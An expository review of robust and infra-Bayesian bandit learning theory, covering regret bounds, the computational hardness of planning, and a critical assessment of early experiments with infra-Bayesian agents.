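An agent with very many options can't try them all, so it needs hypotheses that connect them. In the master's thesis *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy (2024) studies hypotheses that take the form of linear equations.

One of its examples is a city that sets its traffic lights each day. Residents of one neighbourhood cross one junction to reach the beach and another to reach the cinema, and a through road crosses both junctions. The total number of trips from the neighbourhood has a fixed but unknown average, and so does the traffic on the through road. The split between beach and cinema can change for any reason, including the lights. Each hypothesis gives a value for both averages.

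Suppose both junctions give the neighbourhood's drivers 30 seconds of red and 30 of green. A driver meets a red light half the time and then waits 15 seconds on average, so the average wait is 7.5 seconds at either junction. If the beach junction instead has 20 seconds of red and the cinema junction 40, the average waits are 3.3 and 13.3 seconds, and in the worst case everybody goes to the cinema. The through road's drivers also wait longer in total, 16.7 seconds on average instead of 15. Identical timings therefore protect the city against changes in the split. The agent has to learn the two averages to decide how much red time each road should get, but it doesn't have to predict the split.

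In general, a hypothesis in this class is a list θ of Z numbers. For each option x, it allows every distribution whose average outcome y satisfies W equations,

F(x, θ, y) = 0,

where F is linear in θ and in y. Ordinary linear bandits, in which the average reward is a linear function of the option's features, are a special case.

The equations define a flat surface, such as a line or a plane, and the allowed averages are the part of it inside the set of possible outcomes. How easily the agent can learn depends on the angle at which this surface meets the boundary of that set. Kosoy measures the angle by a quantity called the *sine*, the smallest value of

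(distance from p to the set of outcomes) / (distance from p to the allowed averages)

for any point p that is on the surface but outside the set. Suppose the agent measures an average outcome that lies within a distance d of the surface. The nearest allowed average is then at most d(1/sine + 1) away. Kosoy assumes that the reward changes by no more than the distance between outcomes, so the measured reward can fall short of the hypothesis's worst-case value by at most the same amount.

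For example, let the outcomes fill a disc of radius 1. If a line passes 0.6 from the centre, its sine is at least 0.8, and the factor 1/sine + 1 is at most 2.25. If the line passes 0.99 from the centre, the factor can be about 8. A line that only touches the disc has a sine of zero, so even if a measured average is close to the line, we can't say definitely how close it is to an allowed average. With finitely many possible outcomes, the sine is always positive, and it is 1 if the hypothesis fixes the probability of a single event.

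Kosoy's algorithm is called IUCB, for "imprecise upper confidence bound". It keeps a set of hypotheses that the data haven't ruled out and repeats three steps:

1. Find the remaining hypothesis with the highest worst-case value, and the option that achieves it.
2. Play that option until the average outcome is precise enough to shrink the set of hypotheses substantially.
3. Discard the hypotheses that are too far from fitting the average.

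The algorithm optimistically chooses the remaining hypothesis with the highest worst-case value, then plans for the worst the adversary could do under it. While the outcomes satisfy this hypothesis, the agent earns at least that value, which is no lower than the worst-case value of any true hypothesis still in the set, so the agent loses nothing even if the chosen hypothesis is false. If the outcomes violate the hypothesis, the agent discards it. The rule for hypotheses A and B worked in the same way.

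Ignoring logarithmic factors and a term that doesn't grow with T, IUCB's regret is at most of order

R × (1/sine) × Z² × W^(5/6) × √T.

R acts like a condition number, which measures how much a small error in one quantity can distort another that depends on it. Regret grows only logarithmically with T if there is a positive *gap* between hypotheses. A positive gap means that whenever an optimistic hypothesis would lead the agent to a suboptimal option, the average outcomes it allows for that option are at least a fixed distance from those the true hypothesis allows. The agent can then detect the error after a limited number of trials.

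The thesis also proves that the sine, R and Z must appear in any bound of this kind. Regret must grow at least as fast as the cube root of R and at least in proportion to Z, though the upper bound grows as Z². Kosoy does not know whether W is needed. The lower bound for the sine comes from a family of problems in D dimensions whose equations turn into inequalities as the sine approaches zero. In that limit, regret grows at least as fast as T^((D−3)/(D−1)), which is T^0.75 for D = 9 and T^0.98 for D = 101, so no exponent below 1 works in every dimension. Hypotheses A and B are also inequalities, but the agent had only those two to consider.

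### A general measure of difficulty

Appel and Kosoy's theory covers any class of credal-set hypotheses. It adapts Foster and colleagues' decision-estimation coefficient, which compares what an agent might lose by a choice with what it might learn. Let G be the agent's current forecast, which gives one distribution for each option, and let r_G(a) be the expected reward of option a under it. For a positive number γ, one version of the new coefficient is

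min over p of max over M of the average of { V(M) − r_G(a) − γ D²(G(a) → M(a)) },

where the agent draws a with odds p. The original coefficient used the shortfall of option a under M itself. This one compares M's worst-case value with the reward that the agent forecasts, because M now allows a range of rewards for each option.

D is an *asymmetric distance* between sets of distributions:

D(Ψ → Φ) = max over P in Ψ of min over Q in Φ of D(P, Q).

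On the right, D is the Hellinger distance between two distributions. The distance from Ψ to Φ is zero if Ψ lies inside Φ. For example, suppose Ψ contains the coins with a chance of heads from 0.4 to 0.5, and Φ contains those with a chance from 0.3 to 0.7. The squared distance from Ψ to Φ is zero, but from Φ to Ψ it is about 0.021, because the 70% coin is well outside Ψ. Appel and Kosoy use this distance because a wide hypothesis allows every distribution that a narrower one inside it allows, so data that fit the narrow hypothesis are no evidence against the wide one.

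In the two-option example, suppose rewards are always 0 or 1 and the agent forecasts a 50% chance of a reward from either option. Hypothesis B fits the forecast and has a worst-case value of 0.5, so it adds nothing to the coefficient. Hypothesis A has a worst-case value of 0.6 and conflicts with the forecast only for option 1, where the squared distance is about 0.005. If the agent plays option 1 with probability q, the coefficient is therefore 0.1 − 0.005γq, or zero if that is negative. For γ below about 20, the best choice is to play option 1 every time, because the agent can test A only by playing option 1.

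The main theorem uses a "fuzzy" version of the coefficient. In place of γ, it limits the average squared distance between the forecast and the hypotheses to ε². A hypothesis at twice this limit still counts, but with half its weight. Let dec(ε) be the largest value of the fuzzy coefficient for any forecast. An agent that always uses the odds that minimise the coefficient has a regret of at most

2T × dec(ε) + α + 2Tδ, with ε = √(β/T).

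Here β limits the total squared distance from the forecasts to a true hypothesis, and α limits the total amount by which the forecasts overestimate the reward. Each limit holds with probability at least 1 − δ.

The theorem needs both limits because a forecast can fit a true hypothesis and still be too optimistic. Suppose a true hypothesis requires an option to average at least 0.7, and the option averages 0.8. A forecast of 0.9 is too high, but it remains consistent with the hypothesis however long the agent keeps making it.

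### Forecasts from a prediction market

Appel and Kosoy produce the forecasts with an imaginary prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor, who starts with a share of the total wealth and bets against the market's forecast whenever it lies outside the hypothesis's credal set. The algorithm chooses the forecast so that the total wealth stays the same whatever happens.

Suppose the market gives option 1 a 50% chance of paying 1 rather than 0, while hypothesis A requires that chance to be at least 60%. When the agent plays option 1, A's bettor multiplies their wealth by about 1.10 if it pays 1 and 0.90 if it pays 0. If the true chance is 60%, their wealth grows by about 2% a round on average, and faster if the chance is higher. The bettor's wealth can't exceed the total wealth in the market, so the market's forecasts can't stay this wrong for long. If the forecast lies inside the hypothesis's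 set, the bettor stakes nothing.

One further bettor, the pessimist, profits whenever the forecast reward exceeds the actual one, and so keeps the market from being too optimistic for long. For N hypotheses and T rounds, the limits are

β = ln(2N/δ) and α = √T × (2√(ln 2) + √(2 ln(1/δ))).

With 1,000 hypotheses and δ = 0.01, β is about 12, however many rounds there are. Over 10,000 rounds, α is about 470, or 0.047 a round. The limit on β is close to what Bayesian updating achieves for ordinary hypotheses.

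For an infinite class, the agent picks a finite list of hypotheses that come within a small distance of every member, and widens each one by that distance. If some hypothesis in the class is true, so is a widened one on the list. An agent restricted to single distributions couldn't correct for the approximation error in this way.

### What the bounds settle

Appel and Kosoy call a class *learnable* if some algorithm keeps regret below a constant times T^q, for some q less than 1, against every hypothesis. The class is learnable if dec(ε) shrinks at least as fast as some positive power of ε and the agent's forecasts are good enough. If dec(ε) shrinks more slowly than every positive power of ε, the class is not learnable. Even then, regret might grow more slowly than T, for example as T/ln T, in which case the average regret per round would approach zero.

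The theory is less precise about the rate. The table leaves out the cost of forecasting.

| dec(ε) shrinks in proportion to | Upper bound on regret | Lower bound on regret |
|---|---|---|
| ε | T^(1/2) | none from this theorem |
| ε^(1/2) | T^(3/4) | T^(1/2) |
| ε^(1/3) | T^(5/6) | T^(3/4) |

For Kosoy's linear class, the new theory reduces the regret bound's dependence on dimension from Z² to Z, which matches the best result for ordinary linear bandits. With ten dimensions, the bound is ten times smaller. Since average regret after T rounds falls as 1/√T, guaranteeing a given average then takes a hundredth as many rounds.

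The theory also applies to robust Markov decision processes in which the agent doesn't know the credal sets. With S states, A actions, H steps per episode and T episodes, Appel and Kosoy obtain regret of order

H √(S³AT), compared with H² (SAT²)^(1/3) for Tian and colleagues.

One factor of H in the earlier bound comes from a different scale of rewards. If we remove that factor and ignore constants and logarithms, the new bound is lower only when T exceeds S⁷A, which is 20 million episodes for ten states and two actions. The new bound therefore improves the long-run rate, but the earlier bound can be better over fewer episodes. Appel and Kosoy's algorithm is also too slow to run on large problems.

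The proof replaces each hypothesis with a simpler one that keeps only what a good policy needs. For each state and step, the simpler hypothesis specifies one recommended action and a minimum for the expected sum of that action's reward and a score for the next state. It doesn't constrain the other actions. If the original hypothesis is true, so is the simpler one, and low regret against the simpler one implies low regret against the original. Because these constraints are inequalities, the proof shows that inequalities don't always make learning slow. The agent here has finitely many states and actions, whereas the options in Kosoy's hard examples form a continuum.

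### Learning from a prior

The bounds so far apply equally to every hypothesis in a class. If the class is an infinite list of increasingly complex hypotheses, there may be no single bound that covers them all. The agent can then put a prior over the list and choose the policy whose worst-case loss, averaged over the prior, is lowest. One way to build such a prior is to start with complete descriptions of the world, give simpler ones more weight, and replace each with a credal set that contains it and is easier to work with.

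In this setting a hypothesis assigns a credal set over endless histories to each policy. The agent discounts future losses by a factor γ below 1 and scales its total loss to lie between 0 and 1. Its regret under a hypothesis is its worst-case expected loss minus the lowest that any policy achieves. Here a class counts as learnable if the agent can choose a policy for each γ so that its regret under every hypothesis approaches zero as γ approaches 1. A theorem then states that, for a countable learnable class and a prior that gives every hypothesis a positive weight, the policies that are optimal for the prior learn the class. The proof has three steps:

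1. Some family of policies learns the class, and its average regret under the prior approaches zero. This is because finitely many hypotheses carry almost all the weight, and regret under the others is at most 1.
2. The optimal policy has an average loss at least as low, so its average regret is at least as low too.
3. Regret is never negative, so regret under a hypothesis with weight w is at most the average regret divided by w.

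If the average regret is 0.001, regret under a hypothesis with a weight of 1% is at most 0.1. For a hypothesis with a weight of one in a million, the same average gives no useful bound, so the agent may need a much longer horizon to learn it.

Some classes aren't learnable. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* describes two environments in which the first move sends the agent to heaven or hell forever. The move that leads to heaven in one leads to hell in the other, so no policy can have low regret in both. Neither Bayesian nor infra-Bayesian learning theory has a good account of how to handle such traps. The robust bandit setting excludes them by assuming that each option keeps the same credal set after every history, so no choice can permanently lower the value that the agent could guarantee.

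### Has realizability only moved up a level?

Every theorem above assumes that the environment satisfies at least one hypothesis in the class. Formally, this is still a realizability assumption, with sets of probabilities in place of single distributions. If no set in the class allows what the environment does, the regret bounds guarantee nothing.

The new assumption is much easier to satisfy, though. The contrarian machine could break any pattern the gambler added to its hypotheses, because each pattern predicted the machine's output. A hypothesis that leaves the output open can't be falsified this way. For example, "a bet placed by tossing my own coin wins half the time" is true of every machine that can't foresee the toss, however much computing power it has.

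An agent can always make the assumption true by including the hypothesis that anything can happen. But in the two-option example, that hypothesis has a worst-case value of zero, so any policy meets the benchmark, even one that never learns. The benchmark's usefulness therefore depends on how much worst-case value the true hypotheses in the class have.

The benchmark can fall sharply when a good hypothesis is slightly wrong. If option 1 averages 0.59, hypothesis A is false and the benchmark falls from 0.6 to 0.5. The agent can prevent this by adding weaker versions of A, with minimums of 0.59, 0.58 and so on. Adding 100 hypotheses to the original two raises the market's limit β only from about 6 to about 10 when δ is 0.01. But a constraint has to hold in every round, so a single round in which option 1 averages 0.1 makes almost all these versions false. To tolerate rare failures, the agent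 would need hypotheses about longer blocks of rounds.

These results may still not help in a complicated world. The constraints that are simple enough to learn may be too weak to be useful, and those strong enough to guarantee a good result may need nearly as much detail as a complete description of the world. The regret bounds don't resolve this, because they take the class of hypotheses as given. In the traffic example, the constraint on total trips is both simple and useful, but Kosoy assumed it in a deliberately simplified model and did not derive it from data about a real city.

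## Can such agents be computed, and what have the first ones done?

A regret bound limits how much reward an agent loses while it learns, but not how long it has to calculate before each choice. In a robust bandit, the agent may have to search through more hypotheses and options than any computer could check. Appel and Kosoy set this problem aside when deriving their regret bounds.

Kosoy and Pathak studied this question in October 2026. They call a learner efficient if it meets two conditions. Its computing time must be polynomial, meaning it grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of rounds T and of the length of the problem's description. Its regret must also be at most T^q times a polynomial in the description length, for some fixed q below 1. If regret per round only had to approach zero, any slow learner could qualify by waiting. A learner that needs 2^100 steps of calculation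 could play arbitrary options for the first 2^100 rounds, and its computing time would then be no larger than T.

### A growing ellipsoid

Kosoy and Pathak found a fast learner for a case in which the options form a ball and so do the outcomes. (In one dimension a ball is an interval, and in two it is a disc.) The reward is a weighted sum of the coordinates of the option x and the outcome y. A hypothesis consists of linear equations

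Cy + Bx + d = 0

that the average outcome must satisfy. As in Kosoy's thesis, the flat surface defined by these equations must not come too close to merely touching the ball of outcomes.

Suppose an option is a dial setting x between −1 and 1, an outcome is a point (y₁, y₂) in a disc of radius 1, and the reward is y₁ + y₂. Under the true hypothesis, y₁ averages x/2, while the average of y₂ can be anything that keeps the point inside the disc. The adversary can push the average reward down to 0.5 − 0.87 = −0.37 at x = 1, and to −1 at x = 0. The best setting is x = 1, which an agent that doesn't know the equation has to discover.

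The agent combines an option and its average outcome into one list of numbers, (1, x, y). Under the true hypothesis every such list lies on a flat surface L through the origin. The agent keeps an ellipsoid, a stretched ball centred on the origin, as its estimate of the part of L that matters. The simpler of the two algorithms starts with a ball of radius 1/√n and works in blocks of n rounds:

1. For each option x, find the outcomes y for which (1, x, y) lies inside the ellipsoid. These are the averages that the agent thinks the adversary can produce.
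2. If some option has no such outcomes, choose it. Otherwise choose the option with the highest minimum reward over these outcomes.
3. Play that option n times and average the outcomes.
4. If the average falls outside the ellipsoid, stretch the ellipsoid to include it.

The ellipsoid leaves out most of what the adversary hasn't done yet, so the agent is optimistic. The agent earns at least the minimum it expected whenever the average of a block stays inside the ellipsoid. If the average falls outside, the agent may earn much less, but it learns something about L. It may never learn all of L. For example, if the adversary in the dial example always keeps y₂ near 0.3, the agent doesn't find out that y₂ could be lower, but this doesn't reduce its reward.

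The regret of this algorithm grows as T^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors, for the following reasons:

1. An average over n rounds is off by about 1/√n because of chance. Every point of the ellipsoid therefore stays within about 1/√n of L, and a block whose average falls inside costs about 1/√n a round. Over all T rounds this adds up to T/√n.
2. A block whose average falls outside can cost an amount proportional to n. But each of these blocks enlarges the ellipsoid's volume by at least a fixed factor, and the volume can't grow without limit, so their number grows only as log n.
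3. The total is about n log n + T/√n. Longer blocks reduce the second term and increase the first. With n = T^(2/3), both terms are about T^(2/3).

For a million rounds, the blocks are 10,000 rounds long. If we ignore constants and logarithms, the regret is also 10,000, or 0.01 a round.

### Ending a block early

The simple algorithm plays a bad option for the whole block even if the first few outcomes are far outside the ellipsoid. The full algorithm checks after every round. Let p(x, y) be zero at the centre of the ellipsoid and 1 on its surface, and let it grow with the square of the distance from the centre in any direction. The agent chooses the option with the highest score

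U(x) = min over all outcomes y of { r(x, y) + λ p(x, y) },

where r is the reward and λ is a positive number. This replaces the hard boundary with a price for distance, much as Hansen and Sargent's penalised rule does for doubts about a model. The proof has four main steps:

1. With high probability, the reward r(x, y) falls short of the true worst-case value of x by at most c√p(x, y), where c grows only logarithmically with T.
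2. For any λ, c√p is at most λp + c²/(4λ). It follows that the option with the highest score earns at least V − λp(x, y) − c²/(4λ) for every outcome y, where V is the best worst-case value under the true hypothesis.
3. After k rounds of a block, the regret is therefore at most λkp + kc²/(4λ), with p measured at the average so far. The agent can compute kp, and it ends the block when kp reaches 1. Each block then costs an amount proportional to λ, plus about 1/λ for every round.
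4. There are at most about log T blocks, so the total is about λ log T + T/λ. With λ = √T, this is of order √T up to logarithmic factors.

When the agent updates the ellipsoid, it weights each block's average by the number of rounds in the block. Short blocks have noisier averages, so the weighting keeps them from distorting the estimate.

No learner can improve on √T by more than logarithmic factors, because the problem includes ordinary linear bandits, in which the outcome is the reward itself and each hypothesis fixes its average exactly. Because rewards vary randomly, an agent can't reliably detect differences in average reward smaller than about 1/√T after T rounds. It can therefore lose about that much in every round, or about √T in total.

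Kosoy and Pathak write that they proved the T^(2/3) bound mostly themselves. GPT-6 Astra, a language model made by OpenAI, improved it to √T after they gave it their notes.

The constants in the bound are large. For the dial, the explicit formula in the proof only limits regret to about 2 a round over a trillion rounds, although no agent can lose more than 1 a round on average. The algorithm may do far better than its bound, but the paper contains no experiments.

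### Why balls are easy

To choose an option, the agent has to maximise a quantity that is itself a minimum over outcomes. Convex duality turns the inner minimum into a maximum over extra variables, which leaves a single maximisation. The resulting problem is non-convex because it multiplies the option's coordinates by the extra variables, and non-convex problems are often hard. But it has only six quadratic constraints however many dimensions the balls have, since one quadratic inequality describes a ball. Daniel Bienstock proved in 2016 that a computer can solve such problems to any desired accuracy in polynomial time if the number of constraints is fixed. An error of 1/T in each of T rounds adds at most 1 to the total regret.

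A cube in n dimensions needs 2n inequalities, so this method doesn't extend to cubes. Kosoy and Pathak prove that several small changes to the problem make it NP-hard. A fast method for an NP-hard problem would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check, and most computer scientists think no such method exists.

| Set of options | Set of outcomes | Equations | Result |
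|---|---|---|---|
| ball | ball | linear, with fixed coefficients for the outcome | polynomial time, regret of order √T |
| ball | simplex | the same | NP-hard |
| cube or other polytope | ball | the same | NP-hard in general |
| simplex | ball | the same | easy, using Exp3 on the corners |
| ball | ball | coefficients of the outcome depend on the option | NP-hard |

A simplex is a triangle, a tetrahedron or the equivalent in more dimensions. Its points can represent the probability distributions over a finite list of outcomes, so the second row covers one of the most familiar kinds of credal set. A simplex of options is easy because no point inside it is better than choosing among its corners at random, so the agent has only as many options as there are corners.

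The proofs for the hard rows show that *planning*, or finding the best option when the hypothesis is already known, is hard. Learning is therefore hard too, because a fast learner could be used to plan quickly. Someone who knew the hypothesis could run the learner against a simulated adversary that always returned the worst outcome, then pick a round at random. If the learner's regret was low, the option it played in that round would probably be close to the best.

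The proof for the cube uses MAX-CUT, the problem of dividing the points of a network into two groups so that as many lines as possible run between the groups. Given a network with m lines, we can build a robust bandit whose best option solves MAX-CUT for that network.

1. An option gives each point a number between −1 and 1, so the options form a cube.
2. An outcome has one coordinate for each line and one extra coordinate s. It lies in a ball of radius 1, and the reward is s.
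3. The hypothesis fixes the average coordinate for the line between points i and j at (xᵢ − xⱼ)/(4m), where xᵢ and xⱼ are the numbers of the two points.
4. The adversary makes s as low as the ball allows, so the worst-case reward of an option is −√(1 − Σ(xᵢ − xⱼ)²/(16m²)). The best option is the one with the largest sum of squares.
5. The largest sum occurs at a corner of the cube, where every number is −1 or 1. Each line between points with different numbers adds 4 to the sum, and every other line adds nothing.

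For example, take a square with corners A, B, C and D and one diagonal, from A to C. It has five lines.

| Points with the number 1 (the rest have −1) | Lines between the groups | Worst-case reward |
|---|---|---|
| A and C | 4 | −0.980 |
| A | 3 | −0.985 |
| B | 2 | −0.990 |
| none | 0 | −1.000 |

The differences in reward shrink only polynomially as the network grows, so an efficient learner would find the best division of any network in polynomial time.

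An agent can plan quickly and still learn slowly. In another of their constructions, each option is a group of k points, and so is the hidden hypothesis, U. Each pair of points has a score between 0 and 1, and the reward is the average score of the pairs in the agent's group. The hypothesis fixes the score of every pair inside U at 1 and leaves the other scores open, so an agent that knows U can get the maximum reward by choosing it.

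Suppose the adversary takes a network and, in every round, gives each joined pair a score of 1 and every other pair a score of 0. If the network contains k points that are all joined to one another, these scores are consistent with the hypothesis that U is that group. The benchmark is then 1, and a learner with low regret must soon play a group whose points are all joined. Finding such groups is NP-hard. The agent sees all the scores after the first round, so further observations add no information and the only remaining difficulty is the search. A network of 50 points has about ten billion possible groups of ten.

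The last row of the table, for the class from Kosoy's thesis, shows the same gap between observations and computing time. The algorithm IUCB has regret of order √T on this class, so few observations are enough. But the problem is NP-hard, so no algorithm can process those observations quickly in every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. An algorithm may still be fast on the cases that arise in practice.

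### Storing a belief as a list of corners

Aryal and colleagues wrote a program that they describe as the first proof of concept for an infra-Bayesian learning agent. It handles *stateless* problems, in which the agent's actions don't change the situation it faces in the next round.

An infradistribution contains infinitely many a-measures, but as with credal sets, the corners are enough to find the lowest value of any payoff. The program therefore stores only the corners that give the lowest value for some payoff. The infra-Bayesian update is linear before normalisation, so it creates no new corners. The program only has to update each stored a-measure and rescale the results.

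The number of corners depends on how the program combines its hypotheses. The union of ten hypotheses with two corners each has at most 20 corners. A weighted average of the same hypotheses can have up to 1,024 (2^10), because it contains a weighted sum for every way of picking one corner from each. This growth is one reason the method suits small sets of hypotheses.

For repeated choices with independent rewards of 0 or 1, the program replaces the full history with two counts per option: how many times the agent has played it and how many of those plays gave a reward of 1. Before each choice, it computes the lower expectation of every policy on a list, which can include randomised policies, and follows the policy with the highest.

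Aryal and colleagues first checked the program against an ordinary Bayesian agent. They gave both agents the same candidate reward probabilities for two options and stored the infra-Bayesian agent's belief as a single a-measure. In four test environments, with the same random numbers, the two agents' choices and regret were identical, as the theory predicts.

### A guarantee without learning

In the first experiment, option 1 pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and option 2 pays 1 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The probabilities can change every round for unknown reasons. The infra-Bayesian agent always plays option 2, because the lowest expected payoff is 0.4 for option 2 and 0.3 for option 1.

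Aryal and colleagues compare the infra-Bayesian agent with Bayesian agents that are certain of one corner of the allowed range. An agent that is certain that option 1 pays with probability 0.7 and option 2 with probability 0.4 always plays option 1. If the true probabilities are 0.3 and 0.8, it loses 0.5 a round relative to the better option. The infra-Bayesian agent plays option 2 and never loses more than 0.3 a round. But a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the range expects 0.5 from option 1 and 0.6 from option 2, so it also plays option 2 and has the same worst case. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that the Bayesian's choice depends on a prior that the intervals don't determine.

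The infra-Bayesian agent doesn't learn in this experiment. It stays with option 2 even if it keeps getting less reward than option 1 would give. Aryal and colleagues consider this correct, because an adversary could make option 1 look attractive and then lower its reward when the agent chose it.

But an agent can protect itself against that adversary and still learn. Kosoy and Pathak note that robust bandits with finitely many options reduce to adversarial bandits, for which Exp3 has a regret guarantee. With two options and 10,000 rounds, Exp3's regret bound is about 167, so it would earn at least 3,833 on average in any environment within the intervals, compared with the infra-Bayesian agent's secured 4,000. If option 1 gave a reward with probability 0.7 in every round and option 2 with probability 0.4, Exp3 would earn at least 6,833 on average, while the infra-Bayesian agent would still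 earn 4,000. The experiment doesn't include Exp3 or any other algorithm designed for adversaries.

### Newcomb's problem with a fallible predictor

The second experiment is a version of Newcomb's problem with $1 in the transparent box and either $10 or nothing in the opaque one. The agent takes only the opaque box with probability p. A predictor of accuracy α reads this probability and fills the box with probability p(2α − 1) + (1 − α). The agent's average reward in dollars is therefore

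10 × [p(2α − 1) + (1 − α)] + (1 − p).

Raising p by a small amount changes the reward by (20α − 11) times that amount. This factor is positive when α is above 0.55, so an agent should then always take one box, and below 0.55 it should always take both. At an accuracy of 0.8, taking one box earns $8 on average and taking both earns $3. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the program switched between these choices at 0.55 and earned the best possible reward both above and below that accuracy.

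Aryal and colleagues gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. The worst-case rule made no difference because each policy had a single expected reward. An evidential decision theorist would switch at the same accuracy. The experiment shows that the program can evaluate policies that affect a prediction, but it doesn't test whether the agent could discover the predictor from experience. Aryal and colleagues also report optimal behaviour in Death in Damascus and a coordination game but give no figures.

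### What caution costs

The third experiment measures both the benefits and the drawbacks of caution. One of two options gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a safe world, the options have no other effects. In a risky world, the option that gives the reward more often also occasionally causes a loss of 1,000. The published regret figures imply runs of 100 rounds and a 1% chance of this loss each time the agent chooses that option.

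The infra-Bayesian agent assigns ordinary probabilities to which option gives more reward, but none to whether the world is risky. The Bayesian agents assign the risky world a prior probability of 99% or 1%. A greedy Bayesian always plays the option with the highest expected reward, while an agent using Thompson sampling draws a hypothesis from its beliefs and acts on it. The benchmark for regret is an agent that knows the true world.

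| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | infra-Bayesian | 0.045 | 9.6 | 125.8 |
| 99% | greedy Bayesian, prior 99% | 0.045 | 9.6 | 125.8 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling, prior 99% | 0.080 | 38.4 | 115.2 |
| 99% | greedy Bayesian, prior 1% | 0.645 | 624.0 | 960.0 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling, prior 1% | 0.645 | 580.8 | 950.4 |
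| 1% | infra-Bayesian | 0.000 | 39.6 | 40.0 |
| 1% | greedy Bayesian, prior 1% | 0.015 | 0.4 | 5.6 |
| 1% | Thompson sampling, prior 1% | 0.015 | 1.6 | 7.6 |

When almost all worlds are risky, the infra-Bayesian agent does far better than a Bayesian that starts out nearly certain that its world is safe. The catastrophe rate of 0.645 is about what to expect from an agent that plays the trap until the first disaster, since the chance of at least one disaster in 100 plays is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 0.634. But a greedy Bayesian with the right prior does exactly as well as the infra-Bayesian agent on all three measures.

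When almost all worlds are safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret is 39.6, about a hundred times that of the greedy Bayesian. Playing the worse option in a safe world adds 0.4 to regret, so in a typical run the agent plays it 99 times out of 100. The agent uses its observations to identify the option that gives a reward more often, then avoids that option because it would be the trap if the world were risky.

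Playing the better-paying option instead of the other gains 0.4 in a safe world and loses 9.6 on average in a risky one, so the two balance when the chance of a risky world is 4%. A greedy Bayesian therefore starts out cautious if it assigns a risky world any prior probability above 4%, including 50%. The infra-Bayesian agent's large advantage in this experiment is over agents whose prior is below 4% when the worlds are nearly always risky. If the true chance of a risky world is 1%, the better-paying option is the better choice on average.

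Aryal and colleagues claim in their title that infra-Bayesian agents outperform classical reinforcement learning for worst-case robustness. Their results support an advantage over Bayesian agents with badly chosen priors, but not over one with a reasonable prior. They also don't compare infra-Bayesian agents with existing methods that plan for the worst case, such as robust Markov decision processes. It would be fairer to say that the infra-Bayesian agent doesn't need anyone to choose a probability for the risky world, but earns lower rewards when the world is safe.

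Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that their program handles only finitely many outcomes and small sets of hypotheses. They leave continuous states and large learned models to later work. They also note that their agent's regret remains linear, meaning it keeps losing a fixed amount per round. This is partly because of the benchmark. In the experiment with the two intervals, the agent has no regret relative to the worst-case value of 0.4.

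They have published their code, but as of October 2026 nobody seems to have independently replicated their results or written a second implementation. Nor has anyone reported running the ellipsoid algorithm, which has a proven √T bound. The program used in the experiments has no comparable bound.
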